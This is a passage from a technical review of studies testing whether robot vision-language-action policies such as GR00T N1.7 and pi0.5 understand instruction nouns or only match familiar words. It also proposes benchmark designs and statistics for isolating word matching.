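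OpenVLA-OFT lost 45 points on the Goal suite, where it needed the instruction, and none where it could ignore the instruction. Fei and colleagues' argument against keyword matching therefore doesn't apply to the Goal suite. Some of the loss there may come from the test itself, because the researchers removed variants that most policies could solve, and some of the rewrites are very odd English. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* compares the original rewrites with repaired ones.

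### The named object is encoded but has little control

Newer policies also fail goal replacement. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested four of them in the Object suite and two on physical robots. The new target was always visible and within reach, and in the simulation it was an object that the policy had seen in training. The researchers recorded which object the robot committed to, whether or not it completed the task:

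| Setting | Policy | Went for the named object | Went for the original object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| LIBERO-Object | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| LIBERO-Object | FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LIBERO-Object | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| Physical robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| Physical robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% |

The policies did respond somewhat to language. When random nouns replaced the objects in the instruction, GR00T N1.7's success rate in the Object suite fell only from 98.5% to 94.4%. When a random sentence replaced the whole instruction, it fell to 52.8%. The policy apparently relied on the instruction looking normal, though it hardly used the noun to choose an object. In the Goal suite, random nouns lowered its success rate to 75.2% and random sentences lowered it to 4.0%.

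Jiang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to identify the named object from each policy's internal vectors for the instruction. It was almost always right for both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, so the policies had not lost the word. This is a fairly weak result, because we would expect vectors computed from "butter" to differ from those computed from "soup" even if the policy had not linked "butter" to the butter in the image. In one example, the attention from the words "BBQ sauce" stayed on the tomato sauce, which the robot then picked up.

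In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) changed the instruction and then restored the original activations one layer at a time to measure how much each layer contributes to the change in predicted movement. In GR00T N1.7, replacing a noun with the name of an object that wasn't in the scene had almost the same effect as replacing it with a synonym. Reversing a direction, such as left to right, had a much larger effect.

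If naming an absent object has the same effect as using a synonym, the policy can't be making much use of what the noun means. However, the researchers used tasks from the Long suite, where π0.5 could complete most tasks without a real instruction. They also compared predictions with recorded demonstrations instead of letting the robot act, so they couldn't see which object it would have picked up.

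Policies probably learn to ignore a phrase when it doesn't help them predict the right action in training. *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion* (Kurihara and Sunamoto, 2026) gives direct evidence of this. In the Spatial suite, the bowl always goes on the plate, so "on the plate" carries no information. When the instruction named another destination, GR00T N1.7 still put the bowl on the plate in 196 of 200 episodes.

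They then trained this policy on demonstrations with three destinations, and varied how often the phrase matched where the bowl went:

| Demonstrations in which the phrase varied with the action | Bowl placed at the named destination |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16–19% |
| 25% | 72–76% |
| 50% | 84–90% |
| 100% | 90–95% |

With the phrases shuffled at random, the policy put the bowl in the right place 32% of the time, about what guessing among three destinations would give. A modest share of informative examples was enough to make the policy use the phrase, so its design doesn't force it to ignore language.

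### New nouns where the instruction is necessary

The Goal suite is better for detecting word matching because a policy can't succeed there by ignoring the instruction. *LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,092 paraphrases of the suite's ten instructions. Some reword the action, from "turn on the stove" to "fire up the stove" or "could you turn on the stove?" Others reword the object, from "stove" to "cooktop" or "range", and many reword both.

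All seven policy versions tested did worse on the paraphrases. The smallest drop in success rate was from 98.8% to 76.0%, and the largest was from 98.2% to 46.3%. Changing the object noun lowered success rates especially sharply. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 90.0% of the time when the noun stayed the same and 41.7% when it changed. Across the seven versions, this gap ranged from 19.8 to 51.0 percentage points and averaged about 35.

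Indirect requests also lowered the average success rate, from 82.7% with the original wording of the action to about 48% with questions and hints such as "The stove is still off." A hint leaves the listener to infer the action, whereas "range" is just another name for a stove, so it's surprising that the two changes lowered success by about the same amount.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the policies rely on surface-level keyword matching. To check whether the robots were attempting the wrong task, they compared each failed movement with the average successful one. Between 79.5% and 95.5% of failures were further from that average than any success was, and the researchers count these as errors in identifying the task.

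This is suggestive, but distance from a successful path doesn't show where the robot was going. A robot that reached the right object and then stalled until time ran out might also end up far from the average path. The researchers didn't report which object the gripper approached, so readers can't tell whether the robot chose the wrong object or failed to finish.

Training on more tasks didn't narrow the gap between familiar and changed nouns. The gap was 51.0 points for OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four suites, slightly more than for the version trained only on Goal. Presumably the extra tasks rarely used new names for objects the policy already knew.

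*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) reports that newer policies score between 51% and 82% on the same paraphrases. It also found that the best policy overall on LIBERO-Plus ranked fourth on LIBERO-Para, so a policy that copes well with changes to the scene may still be sensitive to wording.

Many paraphrase tests would not detect that a policy only recognizes familiar nouns. In an example from *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), "pick up" becomes "retrieve" and the word order changes, but every version keeps the words "bowl" and "plate".

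### Two bowls, two landmarks

Kurihara and Sunamoto recorded which object the robot approached as well as whether it completed the task. They used a version of GR00T N1.7 that NVIDIA had trained on the Spatial suite.

This suite is an awkward choice for goal replacement because all ten tasks share one goal, so *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) uses no swapped instructions there. The policy often doesn't need to be told where the bowl is, either. When Kurihara and Sunamoto deleted the landmark phrase, completion stayed within 2 points of normal on five tasks, fell by 26 points on a sixth, and fell to 20% or less on the other four.

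Two of those four share a scene with one bowl on a stove and another on a wooden cabinet. The instructions differ only in the landmark, so the policy has to use that word to choose a bowl. The researchers replaced the landmark word with five held-out synonyms for each landmark, such as "hob" and "cooktop" for the stove or "dresser" and "sideboard" for the cabinet. They also tried three made-up words.

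They counted a bowl as chosen if the gripper came within 10 centimeters of it:

| Word for the landmark | Stove: chose the right bowl | Stove: completed the task | Cabinet: chose the right bowl | Cabinet: completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Held-out synonyms | 237 of 250 | 225 of 250 | 223 of 250 | 169 of 250 |
| Nonce words | 0 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 4 of 150 | 2 of 150 |
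| Landmark phrase removed | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 2 of 50 |

With synonyms, the gripper reached the right bowl in about 95% and 89% of episodes. With nonce words it almost never did, so the policy wasn't going to a default bowl whenever the landmark was unfamiliar. A synonym for the other landmark also redirected the robot. When "sideboard" replaced "stove", it went to the bowl on the cabinet in 41 of 50 episodes, and when "hob" replaced "wooden cabinet", it went to the bowl on the stove in all 50.

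This is strong evidence that the robot did not choose the bowl by matching words. The knowledge it used probably came from a frozen pretrained model, as in EMMA's synonym test.

Completion was less reliable, at 90.0% with the stove synonyms and 67.6% with the cabinet synonyms. Only the cabinet figure is clearly different from the 98% with the original word. In the 81 episodes the robot failed with a cabinet synonym, it approached the right bowl 54 times, neither bowl 27 times and the wrong bowl never. An ordinary test would have recorded all 81 as failures to cope with the new word, even though the robot had chosen the right bowl in most of them.

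NVIDIA took the policy's language and vision part from a parent model. When asked which bowl the instruction named, the parent model gave the right bowl the higher score in 199 of 200 cases, although 50 of these didn't depend on the synonym. The policy uses only the first 16 of the parent's 28 layers, so this check can't prove that the policy resolved every word equally well.

### Replacing the vectors for one word

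The researchers then looked for where in the policy the landmark has its effect. GR00T N1.7 works in three stages:

1. The vision-language model turns the images and the instruction into about 150 vectors, one for each token. Most are for the images, and one to four are for the landmark.
2. A small network called the connector mixes information between these vectors.
3. A larger network uses the mixed vectors to generate the movements.

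The experiment replaces the vectors for "stove" with those for "wooden cabinet" and leaves everything else alone. If $h_i$ is the vector at position $i$ and $L$ is the set of landmark positions, the connector receives

$$\tilde{h}_i = \begin{cases} \bar{h}^{\,\text{cabinet}} & \text{if } i \in L \\ h_i^{\,\text{stove}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\bar{h}^{\,\text{cabinet}}$ is the average of the vectors for the words "wooden cabinet" in the same scene. The researchers also did the replacement after the connector, for the landmark and for other groups of vectors. These are the numbers of episodes, out of 50, in which the robot switched to the other bowl:

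| Vectors replaced | Stove task | Cabinet task |
|---|---|---|
| Before the connector: landmark | 50 | 50 |
| Before the connector: rest of the instruction | 0 | 0 |
| After the connector: landmark | 0 | 1 |
| After the connector: rest of the instruction | 0 | 0 |
| After the connector: images | 6 | 1 |
| After the connector: landmark and rest of the instruction | 41 | 47 |
| After the connector: landmark and images | 50 | 50 |
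| After the connector: rest of the instruction and images | 49 | 42 |

Before the connector, the robot's choice of bowl depends on only one or two vectors. After it, the choice depends on all three groups of vectors (the landmark, the rest of the instruction and the images), and any two groups can usually outweigh the third. The number of vectors can't explain this, because the landmark and the rest of the instruction together have about 25 and the images have 128. Kurihara and Sunamoto couldn't determine why two groups are enough.

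The same method can repair a failed synonym. The researchers ran the policy with each synonym, then ran it again with the vectors of the original landmark put in before the connector. The table shows completed episodes out of 50, from a separate run with similar totals:

| Synonym | Unchanged | With the original word's vectors |
|---|---|---|
| cooktop | 49 | 49 |
| range | 47 | 49 |
| cooker | 47 | 48 |
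| hob | 50 | 49 |
| hotplate | 31 | 47 |
| cupboard | 45 | 50 |
| dresser | 39 | 50 |
| chest of drawers | 25 | 50 |
| sideboard | 28 | 50 |
| bureau | 35 | 47 |

Four of the five stove synonyms work about as well as the original word, and "hotplate" accounts for most of the drop in performance. One possible reason is that it contains "plate", the name of the destination, but this is only a guess. Testing only one synonym could have given a result anywhere from 50% to 100%.

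For the five weakest words together, the replacement raised completions from 158 to 244 out of 250. A plausible explanation is that a synonym's vector is close enough to the original word's to select the right bowl, but not close enough for the rest of the policy to carry out the movement reliably. The researchers are more cautious, noting that a failure can be repaired somewhere other than where it began.

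They also found that a popular test of whether a policy uses language can mislead. When they hid all the words of the original instruction from the network that generates the movements, after the connector had processed them, the robot still completed the stove task in 45 of 50 episodes. But deleting only the landmark phrase from the instruction itself reduced completion to zero. The robot could succeed with the words hidden because the connector had already passed their information on to the image vectors.

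### The ramekin task

The most puzzling result comes from a task in which the robot must take the bowl next to a ramekin, a small baking dish. The robot completed the task in 32 of 250 episodes (12.8%) when one of five synonyms replaced "ramekin" in the instruction, and in 107 of 151 (70.9%) when one of three made-up words did. A robot that understood the synonyms should have done better with them than with made-up words, and one that recognized only the word "ramekin" should have failed with both.

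The policy didn't need the word to choose a bowl in this scene, so the task can't show whether it understood the synonyms. The gripper came within 10 centimeters of the right bowl in 225 of the 250 episodes with synonyms and 149 of the 151 with nonce words. It also did so in 36 of 51 episodes with no landmark phrase, and it almost never approached the other bowl.

The difference arose in the last few centimeters. The gripper came within 6 centimeters of the bowl in only 37 of 250 episodes with synonyms, compared with 119 of 151 with nonce words. Restoring the vectors for "ramekin" before the connector raised completion from 29 of 254 to 251 of 251. The wrong vector evidently disrupted the movement even though the robot was heading for the right bowl.

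It isn't clear why nonsense words lowered scores less than real synonyms did. "Ramekin" is a rare word, so a language model may represent it more like a nonsense word than like "small dish". Comparing their vectors would test this. Whatever the reason, a low score with synonyms can't be taken as a measure of how well the policy understands them.

### Training on more than one word

If policies struggle because they were trained with only one name for each object, training them with several names should help. Kurihara and Sunamoto trained GR00T N1.7 further on the same demonstrations, but varied the landmark's name in three tasks. The cabinet was sometimes called a "chest of drawers", the stove was sometimes called a "hotplate", and the ramekin had three alternative names. For comparison, they trained other copies with the original instructions or with varied verbs.

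They then tested the four cabinet synonyms that were still new to the policy. The ranges cover three training runs:

| Further training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 61.5–65.0% |
| Varied verbs | 64.7–69.5% |
| Varied landmarks | 98.5–100% |
| Varied landmarks, connector only | 98.5–99.0% |

Training the policy with one additional name for the cabinet was enough to fix its failures on "cupboard", "dresser", "sideboard" and "bureau", so it didn't need training on every synonym. The variety had to be in the object's name, since varying the verbs made no clear difference.

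Training the connector alone worked as well as training everything after the vision-language model. Copying the newly trained connector into a policy trained on the original instructions also gave 98.0% to 98.5%. But copying all the other newly trained parts instead gave 87.5% to 91.0%, so a repair can also happen outside the connector.

As a side effect of the repair, the retrained policy often drifted to the bowl on the cabinet when a nonce word named the landmark. This happened in 24 to 28 of 50 episodes of the cabinet task. The policy completed the task in only 10 to 15 of the 50, so drift can't account for completion rates near 100%. Drift could still have helped a little, because the repair was measurable only on the cabinet task, as the stove synonyms left almost no room for improvement.

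Lee and colleagues tried varied wording on a larger scale, training their policy, CoTinyVLA, on 800 paraphrases of the 40 LIBERO commands. The paraphrases varied the verbs, the politeness and the names of objects, so a stove might be called a "cooktop" and a black bowl a "dark bowl". On rewritten instructions in the Spatial suite, a version trained without the paraphrases scored 74.6% and one trained with them scored 86.9%. Scores on the other six kinds of change stayed about the same.

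This comparison used one training run of each version, and it doesn't separate the effect of new nouns from that of new verbs or polite phrasing. Some of the new names, such as "stovetop", also keep part of the old one. The final model, which trained for longer, scored 83.7% on rewritten instructions in the Goal suite, where none of the 11 older policies exceeded 56.6%. In the Long suite it scored 68.9%, compared with 94.8% for the best older policy.

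Kim and colleagues chose not to test this remedy because they were concerned that paraphrases from a language model could resemble those in their benchmark. A policy might then do well because it had seen similar wording. The four new words for the cabinet avoid the simplest form of this problem, but they cover only one object.

### One synonym that shares nothing

An appendix to Kurihara and Sunamoto's study has what looks like a much clearer case of word matching. A version of GR00T N1.7 trained on the Object suite succeeded in 432 of 450 episodes (96%) with synonyms that shared a token with the trained noun, but in 1 of 50 (2%) with a synonym that shared no token.

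The researchers ran about 50 episodes for each combination of task and wording, so the 450 episodes cover nine combinations and the 50 cover one. One word isn't enough to tell how synonyms without shared tokens behave in general, especially since results for the cabinet synonyms ranged from 25 to 45 completed episodes out of 50. Results with this word were far worse than with any of those, but the appendix doesn't list the words, so it might be an unusual word or a poor description of the object.

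The researchers also didn't record where the gripper went in these episodes. The policy may have failed to find the object, or reached it and failed to pick it up, as in the ramekin task. The result justifies a larger experiment with several words for several objects, but it doesn't establish that the policy matches tokens.

This version did respond to the noun. The same appendix reports that when the instruction named a different object in the scene, the policy completed its original task in only 1 of 500 episodes. Jiang and colleagues found that GR00T N1.7 still completed the original task 90.9% of the time after the same kind of change. They trained their version on all of LIBERO and used its fixed starting states, whereas Kurihara and Sunamoto varied the positions of the objects. Either difference could matter, so neither figure describes GR00T N1.7 in general.

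The appendix also has evidence against word matching. A version of the policy trained on the Goal suite put the bowl in the right place in 248 of 250 episodes when the instruction used synonyms for the destination, compared with 54 of 150 when the researchers removed the destination. The policy therefore usually needed the phrase to succeed. The synonyms cover five combinations of task and wording instead of one.

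### Telling the three failures apart

The results sort roughly as follows:

| Result | What the robot did | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Another object named, Object suite | went for the original object | ignored language |
| Another destination named, Spatial suite | put the bowl on the plate anyway | ignored language |
| Cabinet synonyms | usually chose the right bowl but often didn't finish | failed execution |
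| Ramekin synonyms | approached the right bowl but rarely finished | failed execution |
| New object nouns in LIBERO-Para | failed, with no record of the object approached | word matching or failed execution |
| One synonym with no shared token, Object suite | failed, with no record of the object approached | word matching or failed execution |

None of these experiments clearly demonstrates word matching. LIBERO-Para comes closest, because its policies need the instruction and do much worse when a noun changes. It also covers many words and seven versions of the policies, so it is much better evidence than the single synonym in the Object suite. Recording which object the gripper approached in LIBERO-Para would help a lot to show whether the policies match words.

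The cabinet result is harder to classify. The robot failed only when the word was new, so in that sense the policy still depended on the vocabulary of its training instructions. But it could still link the new word to the object, since it usually went to the bowl that the word described. Its ability to pick that bowl up and put it on the plate depended on the familiar word.

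## How to design a test that isolates word matching

Every test so far blocks only some shortcuts. For instance, unless a robot needs a new noun to do its task, adding the noun doesn't test whether the robot matches words. A better test would block the other shortcuts too, and researchers have already built most of the parts.

### What each test leaves open

In the table below, "same string" means the text and the world share the entity's name or, for a robot, that the instruction repeats a noun from training. A name has a "familiar meaning" if the agent learned to use it before the test.

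| Test | Same string | Familiar meaning | Co-occurrence controlled | Roles reassigned | Text needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTFM | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Messenger | no | words yes, codes no | for half the entities | yes | yes |
| Hashed adventure games | no | no | no | no | only to recognize situations |
| Mystery Blocksworld | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| *Lomekwi* | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
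| NoLiMa | almost never | yes | no | not applicable | yes |
| Tools with every part renamed | almost never | partly | no | no | mostly |
| LIBERO-Plus, Object suite | sometimes | yes | no | no | no |
| LIBERO-Para | sometimes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Two bowls, two landmarks | no | yes | no | no | yes |

RTFM, Mystery Blocksworld and *Lomekwi* keep the same string on both sides, so an agent could do well by matching strings. In NoLiMa, LIBERO-Para and the two-bowl test, it could do well by using synonyms it knows from pretraining. Using synonyms isn't word matching, but it doesn't show that the agent could learn a new link between a word and a thing. An agent can do well in the hashed games by relying on memory, and in the Object suite by ignoring the instruction.

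Messenger rules out the most shortcuts. Its main gap is that, for half of the entities, an agent can still find the right code by counting.

None of these tests fully separates shared strings from familiar meanings. The two-bowl test comes closest because it has a trained word, synonyms and made-up words, but it lacks a made-up word that the robot learned in training.

### A sock and three containers

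Suppose a robot has to put a sock in a trash can, a laundry hamper or a toy chest. In training, the sock goes in each container equally often, from the same starting positions, so the robot can't tell from the scene which container is correct, and no container has a fixed role. The three containers always appear together, so the robot can't pair names with containers by counting which ones appear together. The training instructions use only one name for each container.

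At test time, only the noun changes:

| | Familiar name | Unfamiliar name |
|---|---|---|
| String from training | "trash can" | "zorp" |
| New string | "dustbin" | "melk" |

The "zorp" cell needs a second copy of the robot, trained on the same demonstrations but with "zorp" in place of "trash can". Both robots can also be tested on "trash can", which is a trained name for the original and a held-out name for the copy. If the original does much better, the cause can't be that the word is rare, long or ambiguous, because both robots receive the same word.

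In a game with a manual, the designer can cross the same two factors by printing either names or codes on the grid and using either English or made-up names in the manual. The rules stay the same in all four versions.

The test also needs an instruction that names another container. Jiang and colleagues substitute the name of every other movable object in the scene in turn, leaving the rest of the instruction unchanged. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* goes further by starting the robot in one task's scene with another task's instruction and degrading that instruction in steps from the original sentence to random letters and an empty string.

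Finally, an instruction that doesn't name the container, such as "put the sock away", shows how often the robot picks the right one anyway. Leaving out the name can give a very different result from replacing it with a made-up word. In one of Kurihara and Sunamoto's tasks, the robot had to take a bowl from the top drawer of a wooden cabinet. It succeeded in 20% of episodes when the instruction left out the phrase about the drawer, but in 93% when a made-up word replaced only "wooden cabinet", presumably because "in the top drawer" still identified the bowl. The sock task avoids this problem because "in the" fits all three containers.

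### A counting program and an agent with the true map

The program that counts words and the agent that receives the true map are two baselines worth copying from Hanjie and colleagues. The comparison with the counting program should also include games with new roles, because txt2π did well on training games that counting can't solve and then failed when the roles changed.

For the sock task, a simple baseline is a program that picks the container whose trained name shares the most tokens with the instruction, and guesses if there's a tie. If a robot's scores closely match the program's across all conditions, the robot is probably matching words too.

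The other baseline is a robot that learned to follow a marker on the right container in the camera image. If this robot also fails when the instruction contains "dustbin", the problem isn't only in finding the container. The new word may be disrupting the robot's movement, as synonyms for "ramekin" seemed to do.

### Measuring overlap in the agent's own tokens

Modarressi and colleagues measured overlap in words, but a language model receives tokens. "Cooktop" and "cooker" are different words, but they share a token if the tokenizer splits them into "cook" plus "top" and "cook" plus "er". The same word can also become different tokens, because many tokenizers represent a word differently when it has a capital letter or no space before it.

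Let $T(a)$ be the set of tokens that the agent's tokenizer produces for name $a$. The share of a new name's tokens that also occur in a trained name $b$ is

$$O(a,b) = \frac{|T(a) \cap T(b)|}{|T(a)|}$$

If the tokens are whole words, "garbage can" has an overlap of 1/2 with "trash can". "Dustbin" has an overlap of 0, even if the tokenizer splits it into "dust" and "bin".

The designer should compare each new name with every trained name, not only the one it replaces. "Clothes chest" would be a poor synonym for the laundry hamper, because it shares "chest" with the toy chest. A robot that matches words would go to the toy chest, and the designer couldn't tell whether it failed because the new name shares no words with "laundry hamper" or because it shares one with "toy chest".

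Synonyms that share a token may also be closer in meaning. Kim and colleagues provide a way to check this. They represent each content word as a vector $e$, match every word $o_i$ in the original instruction with the most similar word $p_j$ in the paraphrase, and average the similarities:

$$S_K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j \cos\big(e(o_i), e(p_j)\big)$$

If the synonyms with and without a shared token have about the same $S_K$, a difference in scores is less likely to come from a difference in closeness of meaning.

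Kim and colleagues combine $S_K$ with a measure of how much the grammar changed, and give policies more credit for succeeding on more distant paraphrases. This helps rank policies, but a test of word matching should report token overlap and closeness of meaning separately. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* warns that a single language robustness score depends heavily on how the researchers built their paraphrases.

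### Where the name can leak back in

Removing a name from the manual or the grid doesn't help if the agent can still get the name another way. The simplest way is through a shared encoder, such as the single set of word vectors in RTFM. Similarly, a model pretrained on captioned images may already connect the word "dustbin" with pictures of dustbins. To test whether the agent can learn a link from scratch, a designer would need made-up names and unfamiliar objects.

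Simulators often give objects readable file names. If an agent receives a list of objects that includes "trash_can_1", it has the object's name even though the designer removed it from the screen. Camera images can also reveal names, since many vision-language models can read the words "tomato soup" on a can. If the manual always describes entities in the order the program lists them, an agent can also link them by position.

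The human interface needs the same check, as Messenger's two-letter labels show.

One easy way to check for leaks is to test the agent before it has learned anything about the task. With newly drawn codes and made-up names, it should do no better than chance. If it does better, it has some other source of information.

### Choosing the replacement words

A replacement often changes more than the designer intended. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) re-examined GSM-Symbolic, a test that puts new names and numbers into school math problems. The new numbers tended to be larger than the originals, and this difference in size explained half of the score changes that remained significant after a stricter analysis.

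Frequency is the most obvious risk with synonyms. If the synonyms that share no token are also rarer, the robot may know them less well. *Language Models are Crossword Solvers* (2024) draws words from fixed bands of a frequency list, such as the 5,000 most common or those ranked from 95,000 to 100,000. A designer could reduce the risk by taking synonyms that share a token and synonyms that don't from the same band.

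Very rare words may not work as familiar names. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) used a model's internal vectors to classify strings as real words or gibberish. The misclassified real words were often rare and complex, and the misclassified gibberish usually resembled real words. This may help explain the strange "ramekin" result, though nobody has tested this explanation on that policy.

Ambiguity is harder to measure. A "range" can be a stove or a distance, and a "bureau" can be an office. Wulff and Cangelosi had Claude Opus 4.6 suggest synonyms and checked them against WordNet and ConceptNet, two databases of how words relate. A database can confirm that two words sometimes mean the same thing, but not that people would use both for the object in this scene. Kurihara and Sunamoto relied on their own judgment to decide whether people would. Showing people a picture of the three containers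 and asking which one is the dustbin would be a better check.

Token length matters because a longer name gives the agent more to process or copy. *Language Models are Crossword Solvers* made gibberish by replacing every letter of a real word at random. This keeps the number of letters the same, but the number of tokens may change. In *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it* (2025), made-up words tended to have slightly more tokens than real ones. Designers should count tokens for each model they test.

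Programs can generate made-up words that look like English. *Words that make SENSE* (2026) used one called Wuggy, then discarded any result that was one letter away from a dictionary word, shared a stem with one or sounded the same as one. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) used UniPseudo, which can give every made-up word the same ending as the real words it is modeled on. This could be a drawback for object names, because an ending like "-er" may suggest a tool.

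If an agent has to write the names back, they should also be hard to confuse. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues required their made-up words to differ by at least three single-letter edits, but ended up preferring single letters as names. A robot doesn't have to write the names back, so short pronounceable words are probably fine.

### Scoring the choice before the outcome

*Lomekwi* splits success into several steps plus the chance of winning by another route. A simpler version works for the sock task:

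$$P(\text{finish}) = P(\text{choose}) \times P(\text{finish} \mid \text{choose}) + P(\text{finish without choosing})$$

Here "choose" means approaching the right container. For the cabinet synonyms in the two-bowl test, the robot approached the right bowl in 89.2% of episodes and finished the task in 75.8% of those. It never finished without approaching the right bowl, so its overall success rate is the product of these two rates, 67.6%.

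The definition of a choice can affect the result. These are the shares of episodes in which the gripper came within different distances of the bowl on the cabinet, when that was the right bowl:

| Distance | Trained word | Synonyms | Nonce words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 cm | 100% | 62% | 1% |
| 10 cm | 100% | 89% | 3% |
| 15 cm | 100% | 100% | 45% |

Synonyms do far better than nonce words at every distance, so the main conclusion holds. But the choice of distance affects how well each seems to work. Nonce words seem to work almost half the time at 15 centimeters, and synonyms seem to fail more than a third of the time at 6 centimeters. A designer should therefore fix the distance before running the test and report the results for a few others.

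### A worked example

The robot's percentages below are invented. They show how often it chooses the trash can when that is the right container. The other columns show what three idealized agents would do: one that matches tokens, one that knows synonyms, and one that always chooses the trash can.

| Noun in the instruction | Robot | Matches tokens | Knows synonyms | Always the trash can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
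| Trained word ("trash can") | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Synonym sharing a token ("garbage can") | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Synonym sharing no token ("dustbin") | 40% | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| Nonce word ("melk") | 35% | 33% | 33% | 100% |
| No noun | 34% | 33% | 33% | 100% |

The robot does 62 points better with the trained word than with no noun, which shows that it uses the noun. The best evidence for word matching is that it does 53 points better with synonyms that share a token with the trained name than with synonyms that don't, even though both kinds are familiar. It does just 5 points better with "dustbin" than with a nonce word, so the meaning of "dustbin" seems to help very little, if at all. It does no better with the nonce word than with no noun, so it doesn't favor the trash can whenever it meets a new word.

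"Garbage can" might still work because it is closer in meaning to "trash can". To check, the designer could say "watering can", which shares the token "can" but refers to something else, in the same scene, where there is no watering can. If the robot still goes to the trash can about 90% of the time, the token is probably guiding it. The designer could also test the copy trained on "zorp". If it finds the trash can only about 40% of the time when told "trash can", the problem isn't specific to "dustbin".

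Now suppose the nonce word "melk" scores 90% and the other scores stay the same. "Melk" has no meaning and shares no token with "trash can", so the 93% for "garbage can" is no longer evidence that the shared token matters. The robot may go to the trash can by default when the instruction contains an unknown noun, but choose roughly at random when the noun is missing. The 40% for "dustbin" no longer measures word matching either. A real synonym scores much lower than a meaningless word, so something about it must be leading the robot away from the trash can. The designer would need to check where the robot goes instead.

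Making each of the three containers the right answer in turn shows whether the 90% comes from a default choice. The instruction is "Put the sock in the melk" in all three cases. A robot that always goes to the trash can will be right only a third of the time. If the robot is still right 90% of the time, something other than the instruction must be revealing the answer, such as a small difference in the starting positions.

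### How many episodes and how many words

To compare two conditions with $n$ episodes each and success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, a common test computes

$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{2p(1-p)/n}}$$

where $p$ is the average of the two rates. Kurihara and Sunamoto required a $z$ of at least 3 in either direction, and set this threshold before measuring anything. If there were no real differences, they would expect only 0.27 false alarms in their 99 comparisons.

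Near a success rate of one half, 50 episodes per condition make the denominator $\sqrt{0.5/50} = 0.1$, so $z$ reaches 3 only when the difference is at least 30 points. With 450 episodes per condition, the denominator is 0.033 and 10 points are enough. In the worked example, the gap between the two kinds of synonym is clear with only 50 episodes each ($z = 5.6$). The 5-point gap between "dustbin" and the nonce word is still unclear with 450 ($z = 1.5$), and establishing it would take about 1,700 episodes per condition.

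These calculations apply only to the words in the test. The psychologist Herbert Clark warned in 1973 against applying such results to words in general. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells his example. Two experimenters each pick some nouns and some verbs and test people on them. One finds a significantly higher result for the nouns and the other for the verbs, because each happened to pick unusual words.

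The cabinet synonyms show how large this problem can be. Their completion rates ranged from 50% to 90%. After subtracting the variation expected by chance, the standard deviation between words is about 15 points. If $\tau$ is this standard deviation, $W$ the number of words and $m$ the number of episodes per word, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{W} + \frac{p(1-p)}{Wm}$$

More episodes per word reduce only the second term, while more words reduce both. With the same 450 episodes per condition, and assuming that words vary as much as the cabinet synonyms did, the result depends heavily on how the designer divides them:

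| Words and episodes | Standard error of the average | Difference needed for $z = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word, 450 episodes | 15 points | 64 points |
| 9 words, 50 episodes each | 5 points | 23 points |
| 45 words, 10 episodes each | 3 points | 13 points |

Five words give only a rough estimate of the spread, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact figure. With a single word, even the 53-point gap in the worked example would not support a general claim about synonyms. Kurihara and Sunamoto made a similar correction for differences between synonyms when they compared the cabinet synonyms with the trained word. It reduced the size of $z$ from 4.7 to 3.6, which still meets their threshold.

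The usual statistical solution is a mixed-effects model, which gives each word its own random effect. For the crossed design, it could take the form

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{right choice}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s + \beta_2 f + \beta_3 sf + u_{\text{word}}$$

where $s$ is 1 if the string occurred in training and 0 otherwise, $f$ is 1 if the meaning is familiar and 0 otherwise, and $u_{\text{word}}$ is how much easier or harder a particular word is. The designer doesn't have to draw the words at random for this to make sense. As *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) explains, it is enough that the researcher could have chosen others.

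This can change a study's conclusions. GSM-Symbolic reported a consistent drop in performance across 25 models. When Długosz and colleagues reanalyzed 20 of them with a random effect for each math problem, only 8 showed a significant change. They also resampled whole problems, rather than single answers, 2,000 times to see how much the estimated effect varied. A robot researcher could easily resample the words in the sock task in the same way.

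Testing more words needn't take more computing time. Kurihara and Sunamoto needed about two minutes for 50 simulated episodes, so 450 episodes would take less than 20 minutes however many words they covered. Finding enough synonyms is harder, since few objects have 45 names. A designer will usually have to use more objects with a few names each, and then allow for some objects being easier to find than others.
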